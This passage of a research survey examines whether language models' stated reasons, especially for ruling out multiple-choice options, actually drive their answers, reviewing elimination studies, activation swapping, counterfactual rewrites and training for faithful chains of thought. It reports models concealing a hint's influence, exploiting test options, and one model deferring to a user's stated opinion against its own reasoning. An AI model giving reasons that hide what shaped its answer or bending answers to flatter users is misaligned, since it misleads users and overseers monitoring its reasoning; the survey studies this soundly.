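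Whether it matters more that a reason is true or that the model relied on it depends on what someone wants from the explanation. A medical student who reads that fibrosis doesn't cause clubbing learns something false, whether or not the model relied on it. A developer trying to fix the model needs to know whether it did. If the false belief drove the rejection, correcting it should change how the model handles other cases of clubbing. If the model instead rejected fibrosis because of the patient's smoking, the correction would improve its explanations but not change its diagnoses. In Rastogi's experiment, the same question arises about the complaints that the profiles refuted.

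RULE contains some indirect evidence about faithfulness. If a model can't recognise the sound reason for rejecting an option, it probably didn't reject the option for that reason. It may have picked the option with the most in its favour, without a separate objection to each of the others. The high scores on subquestions about correct options and the low scores on those about wrong options fit this account. They don't establish it, because a model could use a reason internally and still fail to pick it out from a list of sentences written by people.

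Kawabata and Sugawara also added the human-written reasons to the main questions. With the passage alone, InstructGPT answered 72.2% correctly. Adding the reason for the correct option raised this to 91.4%, which is unsurprising because that reason nearly gives away the answer. Adding the reasons against the wrong options instead lowered accuracy to 66.0%, although they should help almost as much, since ruling out three of four options leaves only one. With both kinds of reason, accuracy was 89.6%, slightly lower than with the reason for the correct option alone.

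InstructGPT did worse when the prompt included sound objections to the wrong options than when it didn't. Evidently, a correct argument against an option can fail to steer a model away from it. This is a reason for caution about prompts that tell a model to work by elimination, and about assuming that a reason for rejecting an option affects the answer just because it comes before the answer. The model may have misunderstood what the objections were for, since the prompt labelled them only "Rationale", and a newer model might handle them better.

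## Do choosing and eliminating lead to the same answer?

If exactly one option is correct, picking it and ruling out all the others are the same task. A model that rejects the spider, the beetle and the bee has only the fly left. This allows two tests of coherence that don't require editing the facts in the question. In the first, the tester checks whether the answer in a single response is the only option that the reasoning didn't reject. In the second, the tester asks the model to pick the correct option in one conversation and the incorrect ones in another, then checks whether the two responses are consistent.

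Choosing and eliminating are equivalent only if the model eliminates every wrong option. Eliminating one wrong option out of four leaves three, so a single elimination determines the answer only when there are two options.

### Asking for the wrong option

In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) tested seven models on two-option questions. They took 500 questions from each of four datasets, two on everyday and social knowledge (CommonsenseQA and Social IQa) and two on science (ARC and OpenBookQA), and kept the correct option and one random wrong option for each question. They asked the models to identify the correct option and, separately, the incorrect one, with ten worked examples for each task. The elimination examples contained only reasons against the wrong option, which was meant to discourage the models from finding the right answer first and then naming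 the other option.

The models' outputs were slightly random, so the researchers also repeated each prompt to see how often a model's answer stayed the same. The table averages the results over the four datasets, for the version in which the models reasoned before answering. The last column shows how often the two instructions led to the same conclusion.

| Model | Accuracy, choosing | Accuracy, eliminating | Choosing agrees with itself | Eliminating agrees with itself | Choosing agrees with eliminating |
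|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 83% | 97% | 92% | 82% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 91% | 83% | 93% | 86% | 81% |
| Falcon 180B | 90% | 78% | 93% | 84% | 76% |
| Falcon 40B | 84% | 60% | 88% | 71% | 57% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 84% | 53% | 87% | 70% | 51% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81% | 52% | 85% | 69% | 50% |
| Falcon 7B | 63% | 46% | 82% | 80% | 29% |

Every model was worse at eliminating than at choosing. Answers from the two strategies matched each other less often than answers from repeated runs of either strategy, so randomness in the outputs can't explain the disagreement.

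For the smallest models, choosing and eliminating may disagree because the models often give the correct option when asked for the incorrect one. Falcon 7B's two strategies agreed 29% of the time, and in the other 71% it named the same option as both correct and incorrect. When LLaMA-2 13B answered without reasoning, it eliminated the right option on about 73% of the questions in three of the datasets. Random guessing would have done so about half the time, so the model must often have identified the right option and given it anyway, ignoring the word "incorrect". Balepur and colleagues suspect that training data contains many explanations of why an answer is right and few of why one is wrong.

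The larger models mostly followed the instruction, so their disagreements are more informative. GPT-3.5's answers under the two instructions agreed 82% of the time. Given its accuracies, agreement would have been about 77% if its errors under the two instructions had been unrelated, so it mostly failed on different questions under each instruction.

Reasoning did not reliably help with elimination. It made all three Falcon models worse on all four datasets, and Falcon 180B fell from 91% to 79% on CommonsenseQA. The researchers read 50 failed responses and found mostly faulty reasoning and arguments that supported the wrong conclusion. For example, on a question about which biomolecule has no carbon–nitrogen bond, the model correctly explained that carbohydrates contain no nitrogen, but then concluded that "carbohydrate" was the incorrect answer. Negated questions like this one were a common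 source of errors, because asking for the incorrect answer adds a second negation.

These models are now several generations old, and the researchers did not test GPT-4. But Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*, found a similar weakness in newer models. On the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% when it chose directly and 28.8% when they asked it for incorrect options and removed them one at a time. They read its answers from the probabilities of the option letters, so misread text was not the cause. But small errors accumulate over nine eliminations. A model that kept the right option 95% of the time at each step would have it after nine steps only 63% of the time.

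### Why other elimination methods report gains

Several papers report that elimination makes models more accurate. In most of them, the researchers ask the model which option is right, discard the options that score badly, and ask again, so the model never has to say which option is wrong.

*PoE* (Ma and Du, 2023) introduced a method of this kind. The model scores every option, the method replaces those that score below average with a placeholder, and the model chooses among the rest. With FLAN-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, this beat an ordinary multiple-choice prompt on five of eight tasks. The largest gains were on logical reasoning, and Ma and Du tested that pattern on eight more tasks. Accuracy rose by 7 to 19 percentage points on the four logical tasks and fell by 2 to 6 points on the four that relied on common sense or social knowledge.

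Zhu and colleagues score the option letters instead. They first correct for the model's bias toward certain letters, then remove the low-scoring options and reletter the rest. Averaged over six models, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 75.9% on seven-option arithmetic questions and from 46.3% to 48.9% on MMLU-Pro. On questions with only three options, the gain was less than one percentage point.

*Exclusion of Thought* comes closest to elimination by reasoning. In this method, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Exclusion of Thought*, have the model write several chains of thought and estimate its confidence in each option. They drop the option with the lowest confidence, rebuild the question without it and repeat until the model clearly prefers one option. In their example, a model has to estimate a bathtub's volume and first picks 80 litres. It then rules out 8 litres, because a teapot can hold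 several, and 8,000, because that much water weighs 8 tonnes. With two options left, it chooses 800, which the paper treats as correct. (The first response had estimated 150 to 300 litres, which is closer to 80.)

Fu and colleagues claim that recording the eliminations makes the model's reasoning more transparent. The record does show which options the method removed and when. But under their formulas, an option is removed because its confidence score is low, and the confidence in excluding it is one minus that score. The remark about the teapot affects the calculation only if writing it changed the score. So the record could correctly show which options were ruled out but give the wrong reasons for ruling them out.

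Fu and colleagues attribute the benefit to removing distractions. When they took two wrong options out of a set of mathematics questions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 36% to 57%. This is limited evidence, because cutting four options to two also raises a guesser's accuracy from 25% to 50%. Adding obviously wrong options is a better test, since they shouldn't lower the accuracy of a model that recognises them. Adding one such option lowered accuracy on algebra questions from 29.9% to 24.6%. The more recent *Inclusion-of-Thoughts* (Ghasemi Madani, Han and colleagues, 2026) also has the model filter the options, to stop it from switching between right and wrong ones.

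These gains don't contradict the failures that Balepur and colleagues found. With two options, a method that discards below-average scores can't disagree with choosing. If the model gives the options probabilities $a$ and $b$, with $a > b$, then

$$b < \frac{a+b}{2} < a$$

so it always eliminates the option it would not have chosen. With more options, the model's first choice still always survives, because the highest score can't be below average. The answer can change only when the model looks again at the shorter list. Agreement between choosing and eliminating is therefore built into the first step and says nothing about whether the model has reasons against the other options.

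Models may also eliminate options without being told to. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (2026) compared 27 models on 15 sets of questions, with and without the answer options, and found that reasoning models were especially good at exploiting the options. A model can do this by ruling out unlikely options, but it can also work backwards from each option or notice patterns in the list.

### Swapping the model's internal state

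In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal cause of the disagreement. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they asked for the correct options or the wrong ones. Unlike Balepur and colleagues, they used four-option questions and asked for all the wrong options. The questions came from 17 subjects in MMLU and from a Chinese medical exam, MedQA-CH.

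The researchers added a new token to the end of each prompt, one the models had never seen in training. The token had no meaning of its own, but the activations at its position (the numbers the model computes there, layer by layer) contained information from the preceding text. The researchers padded the instructions to equal length so that the token was in the same position in both prompts.

The activations for the two prompts were mixed together in the early layers and clearly separate in the middle ones. Gao and colleagues ran one prompt and saved the token's activations in those middle layers. They then ran the other prompt with its text unchanged, but replaced the corresponding activations with the saved ones. The table shows the results before and after the swap.

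| Model and questions | Accuracy, choosing | Accuracy, eliminating | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 65.5% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 66.3% | 75.5% → 76.6% |
| Qwen, MedQA-CH | 77.1% → 80.3% | 74.4% → 77.5% | 78.1% → 81.6% |
| GLM, MMLU | 66.5% → 69.2% | 68.7% → 72.4% | 73.0% → 78.2% |
| GLM, MedQA-CH | 75.9% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 77.9% | 78.7% → 82.5% |

Even before the swap, these models were about as good at eliminating as at choosing, and GLM was slightly better at eliminating on MMLU. The large gap from 2023 doesn't appear here, but a model can have similar accuracy with both methods and still reach different answers on individual questions.

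The overlap is the Jaccard index of two sets. If $C_1$ is the set of questions the model gets right when choosing and $C_2$ the set it gets right when eliminating, then

$$J = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

Questions that the model gets wrong both times are in neither set, so the index doesn't distinguish between choosing the beetle both times, which is coherent, and choosing the beetle once and the bee once. It measures only how much the correct answers overlap, and it tends to rise with accuracy. The published figures also imply the share of questions that a model got right under only one prompt. For GLM on MMLU, this share fell from about 21% to 17%, while for Qwen it stayed close to 18%. Some of that disagreement may come from ordinary sensitivity to wording.

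The scoring also makes the accuracy gains harder to interpret. Each prompt had two wordings, and the researchers counted a tie as an error, so a model got credit only if it was right under both. A swap could therefore raise the score just by making the model's answers to the two wordings agree more often. An answer also counted as right if it included the correct option, even if it named others too. However, the number of wrong options the models ruled out rose more often than it fell after the swap, so naming extra options probably doesn't explain the gains.

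Several controls suggest that the activations' content matters. Adding the token without a swap barely affected accuracy, and replacing its activations with zeros or random numbers disrupted the responses much more than the swap did. Swapping the activations of the prompt's last ordinary token had little effect. But combining the votes from both prompts without a swap accounts for much of the benefit. On MedQA-CH, this gave Qwen 80.2% accuracy, compared with 81.6% when the votes came from both swapped versions.

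The experiment shows that the activations at that position differ between the two prompts and influence the answer, but it doesn't show what they represent. If they carried the whole instruction, pasting those from the elimination prompt into the choosing prompt should have made the model list wrong options, and accuracy would have collapsed. Both prompts contain the question, so the activations might instead carry a tentative answer to it, or they might carry a degree of caution. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that each prompt may produce several finer states, related to the subject or to uncertainty, which their method can't separate.

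The swap also happens before the model writes anything. It could change the answer by changing the reasoning the model then writes, or it could affect the reasoning and the answer separately. It therefore gives evidence about a cause that precedes the text, but not about whether a written reason against the bee had any effect.

### Does the answer follow from the text?

Checking whether the reasoning in a single response matches its answer requires only the text the model wrote. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, removed the final answer from models' reasoning and had another model, Llama-4-Scout, judge which option the remaining text supported. They tested about 65,000 responses from six models, on history, politics and general facts in six languages. In English, the text supported a different option from the model's answer in 0.9% to 3.1% of cases, depending on the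 model. In Korean, the range was 8.5% to 13.3%, but the judge read English translations, which may have caused some of the mismatches.

Mismatches were much more common when the answer was wrong, at 3% to 13% in English and 18% to 28% in Korean. Ovalle and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the models' uncertainty. The judge may also have sometimes answered the question from its own knowledge instead of following the text. Its choice would then match right answers and differ from wrong ones, regardless of the reasoning. The judge chose the same option as human readers in only 15 of 24 cases, so the low English rates are imprecise.

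*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) distinguishes six kinds of mismatch and uses a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find them in records of AI safety tests. The examples in the table are invented and assume the model answers "fly".

| Kind of mismatch | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text doesn't address the question | "I have to classify an arthropod." |
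| Contradictory reasoning | The text argues for incompatible conclusions | It rules out the bee for having no stinger, then argues that the specimen is a bee |
| Apparent confusion | The text leads to no conclusion | Scattered remarks about legs, eyes and flowers |
| Reasoning reversal | The text reaches one conclusion and the answer is another | It rules out everything except the beetle |
| Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores a point the text raised | It says the eye count may be unreliable, and the answer takes no account of this |
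| Perfunctory reasoning | The text is too thin to support the answer | "It has six legs, so it is a fly." |

Reversal is the clearest failure of elimination, because the model gives an answer that its reasoning had ruled out. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to identify which stage of its development a piece of code came from. In its reasoning, it first favoured pretraining, then concluded that the question's framing pointed to an evaluation, but it still answered "pretraining".

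Across three models and several tests, the scanner flagged between 0% and 26% of responses. The 0% comes from a test with only one response per model. On open-ended moral questions, it flagged about 1% of responses from DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini, and 10% from gpt-oss-120b. On multiple-choice questions about stages of development, it flagged 26% from Gemini, 15% from DeepSeek and 7% from gpt-oss-120b. Santano suggests that for some models, reasoning is a formality when they only have to give a letter.

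But most of the flagged responses had absent or perfunctory reasoning, and few had a conclusion that conflicted with the answer. Some of Gemini's reasoning may have looked thin because Google provides only a summary of it. One DeepSeek response counted as inconsistent because it contained no reasoning. On 60 labelled examples, 96% of the responses the scanner flagged were inconsistent, but it found only 71% of the inconsistent ones and correctly labelled none of the five with contradictory reasoning.

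If a text rules out every option but the beetle and the model answers "fly", the text can't fully explain that answer, even if the model only slipped in writing the letter. Some of the stated reasons may still have mattered, since the model could have rejected the spider because of its legs before making a mistake about the beetle. Different answers to two prompts are weaker evidence against either text, because the model made two decisions under different instructions and each text could accurately describe its own decision.

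Agreement is easier to produce without faithful reasons, as in the earlier example of the professor's remark. Santano therefore treats consistency as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model's reasoning. Using two prompts makes such agreement harder to produce, because the model can't see its other answer. But a model that has memorised "fly" will still pick it in one conversation and reject everything else in the other, and it can write reasons to fit each answer.

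## Can a model say what would have made it choose another option?

A tester can edit the question, as Rastogi did, or ask the model to do it. After a model answers "fly", the tester asks it to rewrite the description so that it would answer "bee", then gives it the new description in a separate conversation. If it answers "bee", the rewrite is valid. Researchers call the rewrite a self-generated counterfactual explanation, because it should show a reader what the answer depended on.

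### Does the rewrite get the intended answer?

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. Each model first answered a question, and the researchers then gave it a different answer to aim for. This target was another label chosen at random or, in mathematics, the model's own answer plus a number between 1 and 10.

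In one problem, a box holds 2 pounds of jelly beans. Brownies triple the weight, more jelly beans add 2 pounds, and gummy worms double the total, bringing it to 16 pounds. The researchers asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to change the problem so that the answer would be 25. The model changed the first 2 pounds to 3, which gives 22, whereas 3.5 would have given 25. When it solved the new problem, it answered 26.

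The table shows how often the rewrites of the four largest models were valid.

| Task | Llama 70B | Mistral 24B | Gemma 27B | DeepSeek R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about people, such as loans | 90% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Income above $50,000, from census data | 67% | 53% | 100% | 34% |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 88% | 82% | 75% | 77% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94% | 98% | 99% | 92% |
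| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87% | 84% | 23% | 72% |
| School mathematics | 13% | 0% | 6% | 3% |

Mathematics is the hardest case, partly because the target is one exact number. Mistral's score rose from 0% to 86%, though, when the earlier conversation stayed in its context. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues see this as a flaw in how the models reason, since the earlier conversation should be irrelevant to the rewritten problem. A simpler explanation is that the conversation contained the target number and the model repeated it. Either way, testing a rewritten problem in the same conversation shows very little about whether the model can say what would have changed its answer.

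In a second version, the model first had to name the parts of the input that had led to its answer, then change only those parts. This is close to a test of stated reasons, because if those parts determined the answer, changing them should be enough to change it. Validity was lower than with the simpler request in 30 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, and higher in 11. For Llama 70B on decisions about people, it fell from 90% to 47%. These failures don't necessarily mean that the stated reasons were wrong, because a model could name the right parts and then rewrite them badly, as Llama did with the jelly beans.

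Even the valid rewrites may explain little, because if a model makes a negative review positive by replacing most of it, we don't learn which words mattered. For film reviews, the valid rewrites changed between 42% and 80% of the text on average, depending on the model.

### How small a change is enough?

The most informative rewrite would change only as much as necessary to change the model's answer. Nobody can search every possible rewrite of an ordinary text for the smallest one that works. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using three small artificial datasets that contained every combination of a few features. For one dataset, the model had to predict whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, which made 1,600 possible houses. The other two were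 about income (from age and education) and heart disease (from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol).

The researchers had seven models classify every case. They therefore knew where each model's answer changed, and could find the nearest case with the opposite answer. For numerical features, the distance between two cases $z$ and $z'$ with $m$ features is

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{R_k}$$

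where $R_k$ is the range of feature $k$. The houses have between one and five bedrooms, so adding a bedroom covers a quarter of that range. With four features, it moves the house by 0.25/4 = 0.0625. The excess distance is how much further the model's rewrite goes than the smallest change that would have worked:

$$\text{excess} = d(z, z_{\text{rewrite}}) - d(z, z_{\text{nearest}})$$

When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, OpenAI's o3 always gave a valid one. The average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease, on a scale where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes. In 46% of the cases where o3 had to make a house cost more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum for every other feature.

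When o3 was asked for the smallest change that would work, its excess distances fell to between 0.01 and 0.02, but only about 40% of its rewrites were valid. Across all seven models, the share of valid rewrites on the income questions fell from 97% to 36%. The models found a smallest valid change in 3% of cases with the simple request and 15% with the stricter one, and no model found one more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

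Mayne and colleagues checked several explanations for these failures. Random variation in the answers was not the main cause, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid rewrites on the income questions stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. Difficulty measuring distance did not explain the failures either, at least for the best models. Given a house and four alternatives, o3 identified the nearest alternative in all 1,000 trials.

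A more likely cause is that the models did not try to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning texts by a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model, the researchers found no explicit attempt. The model often wrote about the classifier as if it were a separate system it couldn't consult. Telling the model to predict its own answers step by step raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and its predictions were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

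These results count less against elimination reasons than they may seem to. Suppose a model rejects "more than $1.5 million" because the house is too small. It could be right that the area counted against that answer but wrong about how much more area would change its answer. Edits written by an experimenter test only whether the area counted. o3's success with the largest house doesn't support any particular reason, because that rewrite changed all the features at once. With only two possible answers, none of these rewrites could show that a change helps one rejected option more than another.

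### Can a reader predict the next answer?

A tester can also change the question, rather than ask the model for a rewrite, and check whether the model's explanation helps someone predict the new answer. This property of an explanation is called counterfactual simulatability. Hase and Potts trace the idea to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017). Chen, Zhong and colleagues developed it into a test of language models' explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2024), arguing that a good explanation should let people predict how the model handles related inputs.

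The reader, who may be a person or a second model, predicts what the tested model will answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Someone who has read "not a bee, because bees have a stinger" will probably predict "bee" when the tester adds a stinger to the specimen. If the model still answers "fly", the explanation misled the reader. But the reader might have predicted correctly without the explanation, so the tester has to compare predictions made with and without it.

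*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) made this comparison for different kinds of explanation. Three open models answered 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same Wikipedia passage. Another model, GPT-5-mini, saw the answer to the first question and predicted the answer to the second. Some explanations came from the models themselves. Others came from a program that altered parts of the passage and measured how much the answer changed. A fixed template turned the program's results into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

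| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Self-explanation after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Most influential word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

The self-explanations were much less useful than a plain template that quoted the right sentence. Chains of thought were the most useful, but about three quarters of their gain came from information that would help predict the answers of any of these models, rather than from what they revealed about a particular one. When GPT-5-mini read Llama's chain of thought and predicted the other two models' answers, its accuracy still rose by 18.2 points on average.

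In one example, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and GPT-5-mini first predicted that the model would give a date. After seeing the model's chain of thought, which said that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The chain of thought had practically answered the second question, so the better prediction is little evidence of why the model answered the first question as it did.

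Hong and Roth chose the second question at random from those about the same passage. A test of elimination reasons could be more demanding, because the reason determines what to change. Suppose most readers would still expect "fly" after an edit, and only the stated reason implies "bee". If the model then answers "bee", that is better evidence that the reason describes the model.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues take a more favourable view of self-explanations in a later paper, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which Hong and Roth cite. They argue that self-explanations help predict models' behaviour. This is compatible with models' poor results at identifying the smallest change that would switch their answer, since a reader can often predict an answer without knowing exactly where it would switch.

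### Adding a reason, or contradicting one

A tester can also insert words into the input and, if the answer changes, check whether the new explanation mentions them. If it doesn't, the explanation counts as unfaithful. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) used this test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses a version in which a language model inserts a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb.

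In one case, a model had to choose between two sentences and picked the first, explaining that paying taxes is a good thing. After the researchers inserted "ardently", it picked the second and gave exactly the same explanation. That explanation leaves out "ardently", and it can't account for the model choosing the second sentence over the first, since the model had given the same reason for the opposite choice.

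Like a hint test, this test detects influences that a model leaves out of its stated reasons, but not whether the reasons it does state had any effect on its answer. It also covers only questions where a stray word is enough to change the answer.

Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, contradict the explanation instead. An earlier version of the paper, *FaithLM* (2024), gives an example in which a model is asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The model answers no, and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. A language model writes the opposite, that similar poles pull each other closer, and the researchers put this statement before the question. The tested model now answers yes. The score for an explanation $E$ of the answer to question $X$ is the change in the model's output $f$ when the contrary statement $\neg E$ is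 added:

$$S_E = f(X) - f(X \mid \neg E)$$

The method can test reasons that can't be tested by editing the facts in the question. For example, it could tell the arthropod model that bees have no stinger, without changing the model's weights the way unlearning does. If the stated reason mattered, the model should shift toward the bee. However, FaithLM checks only whether the model shifts away from its original answer, not which option it shifts toward.

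A high score is also easy to misread. As with a repair edit, the model may respond to the new statement even if it first answered for another reason, such as remembering the question. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 wrote the explanations for answers given by the two smaller models being tested, Vicuna-7B and Phi-2. An explanation can therefore score well because its opposite is a strong argument for a different answer, regardless of who wrote the explanation or what produced the first answer.

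FaithLM then tries to raise this score. The explaining model is given its earlier explanations with their scores and writes new ones, stopping after 20 rounds or once the contrary statement changes the answer. Scores rose on all three datasets in the 2024 experiments, and Chuang and colleagues report that the new explanations agree better with human ones. But the method could favour an explanation that merely restates the answer. For example, "positive poles cannot pull each other closer" gives no reason for the answer, yet it could score well because its opposite supplies the model with a new answer.

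### Training models to be predictable

Hase and Potts train the tested model itself. Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training, rewards a chain of thought when it lets a second model, the simulator, predict the tested model's answer to a changed question. In the main version, the changed question is the original with a hint removed. The simulator reads the original question, the chain of thought and the answer, then predicts what the tested model would answer without the hint. To earn the reward, the chain of thought must describe the hint's influence if there was one and must not describe an influence if there was none.

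If the simulator predicts wrongly, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite its chain of thought, saying explicitly that the hint influenced it, so that the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful text more likely and the original text less likely. This worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning, where the model has to produce a faithful chain of thought by chance. Rewriting reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten hours.

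On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator at first detected 12% of the cases in which a hint had changed gpt-oss-120b's answer. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning text. Hase and Potts also tried prompting Qwen3-235B, telling it to meet Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness and, separately, describing the test to it, but training beat the best of their prompts by 25 points.

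Training did much less for hints against an option. In this experiment, the researchers marked an option with a fake code comment such as "INCORRECT answer, do not show to LLM". These hints changed Qwen3-235B's answer 18% of the time, nearly as often as hints in favour of an option (22%). To score disclosure, Hase and Potts combine the share of real influences that the simulator detects with the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly recognises:

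$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{detection rate} \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate})}$$

This score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. Hase and Potts suspect that the negation in hints against an option causes the difficulty. All their questions had just two options, so a hint against one was in effect a hint for the other, yet the model still didn't learn to report it reliably. This failure matters most here because an elimination reason is supposed to state what counted against an option.

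Training also improved predictions only slightly, by about 2 points, when the changed question was not about a hint. A language model wrote these related questions, for example by replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral one. Hase and Potts kept only the new questions on which the simulator and the tested model gave different answers, so the simulator couldn't succeed by answering for itself. On two of four datasets, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from its reasoning text, and on MMLU there was no improvement. Training on hints didn't help with these questions, and training on these questions didn't help with hints.

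In one example of training that led to better predictions, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and the user adds, "I think the answer is no". Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted this opinion, reasoned that eating a doughnut is minor, and answered no. After training, it argued that she had disregarded her husband's wishes, which supports yes, but then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and still answered no.

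The new text gives a more honest account of the user's influence, and it correctly implies that the model would answer yes without the remark. But nobody tested whether the model would do so because of the husband's wishes. A chain of thought could earn the full reward by listing invented reasons and then ending with "without the hint, I would have said yes." That forecast is useful for monitoring the model, but it wouldn't show whether any of the reasons had an effect. To find out, a tester could remove the husband's plan to eat the doughnut in the morning and see whether yes becomes less likely.

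### Does more elimination mean that the reasons matter?

*CEDAR-GRPO* trains for better explanations of observations. Its reward averages three scores: whether the answer is correct, how many of the observed details the reasoning accounts for, and whether the reasoning moves from the evidence to the explanation instead of the other way round. None of the scores rewards ruling out alternatives or helping a reader predict the model's answers.

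The researchers trained four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 11 tasks not used in training. On average, accuracy was 7.4 percentage points higher than for the untrained models and 2.7 points higher than for models trained only for correct answers. The researchers also had a language model score the reasoning of one of the four, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model, for explicitly ruling out rival explanations. The average score was 0.79 before training, 0.97 after training for correctness alone, and 1.29 after training with the full reward.

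A rise in both eliminations and accuracy doesn't show that the eliminations improved the accuracy. The reward for covering more details may have led the model to write more about each option, including why some failed, while its choices improved for other reasons. On murder mysteries, where ruling out suspects seems especially important, training for correctness alone raised this model's accuracy from 26.4% to 56.4%, and the full reward added less than one percentage point. But the elimination score is an average over ten datasets, so it can't be compared directly with the accuracy on one of them. The researchers also acknowledge that using a language model to judge the reasoning is somewhat circular, because similar judgments supplied part of the reward.

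The paper's example would make a good test. Brad gazes into a fountain, then walks away whistling, and the model has to decide whether he wished on a shooting star or with a penny. The trained model's stated reason for rejecting the star is that Brad would have had to look up at the sky, but he was looking into the water. A tester could add to the story that the night sky was clearly reflected in the fountain. If the stated reason mattered, this addition should make the model more likely to choose the shooting star than an irrelevant sentence about the fountain would.

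Running the same test before and after training would show whether training made the model rely more on its reasons for rejecting options or only write more of them, which a count of eliminations can't show. The effect of the added reflection should grow if the model relies on these reasons more, but the effect of each should stay about the same if it only writes more of them. Neither CEDAR-GRPO nor Hase and Potts measured this.

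## When does such a test give the wrong verdict?

A test gives a false negative when the model relied on its stated reason but the repair edit doesn't change the result. It gives a false positive when the edit changes the result even though the model didn't rely on that reason. Careful controls prevent only some of these errors.

### Two objections that are each enough

Suppose again that the description also mentions two wings, and the model rejects the bee because the specimen has no stinger and only two wings. If either objection is enough to rule out the bee, adding only a stinger or only a second pair of wings won't change the answer, because the other objection remains. A tester who made just one of these edits would wrongly conclude that the objection it removed had played no part.

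The table shows how four invented models would treat the bee, depending on which objections they use.

| Stinger | Wings | Either objection is enough | Both objections are needed | Only the stinger matters | Neither matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Two | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Yes | Two | Reject | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| No | Four | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |
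| Yes | Four | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |

If the tester only adds a stinger, a model that uses both objections and a model that uses neither can give the same answer. Making both edits separates those two models, but a model that uses only the stinger objection would also accept the bee. The tester therefore needs four versions of the question, with neither edit, each edit alone, and both edits. Three objections would need eight versions, not counting controls. Rastogi asked for one reason per question and so did not record any second objection.

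Measuring log-odds helps if the objections' effects add up. Each objection then lowers the bee's score, so repairing either one raises it, even if the fly still scores higher. But if one objection alone is enough to push the bee's score as low as it can go, repairing the other will not change any readout.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. Their usual example is a forest fire with two causes, such as lightning and an arsonist's match, either of which would have been enough to burn the forest. *Causes and Explanations* (2013) gives a version with two matches, in which the forest survives only if neither is lit. This has the same truth table as the model for which either objection is enough. The "but-for" test, which courts use, counts something as a cause if the effect would not have happened without it, so neither match passes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual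 Theories of Causation* (2001) explains, this kind of dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. David Lewis thought people have no clear intuitions about overdetermination, so he did not use such cases to judge theories of causation.

One test that does give a verdict, a definition by Halpern and Pearl, lets us change the other circumstances before checking whether a factor makes a difference. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) applies it to the fire. If the arsonist drops no match, the fire depends on the lightning, and if there is no lightning, it depends on the match, so both are causes. For the bee, we would give the specimen four wings and then check whether a stinger makes a difference.

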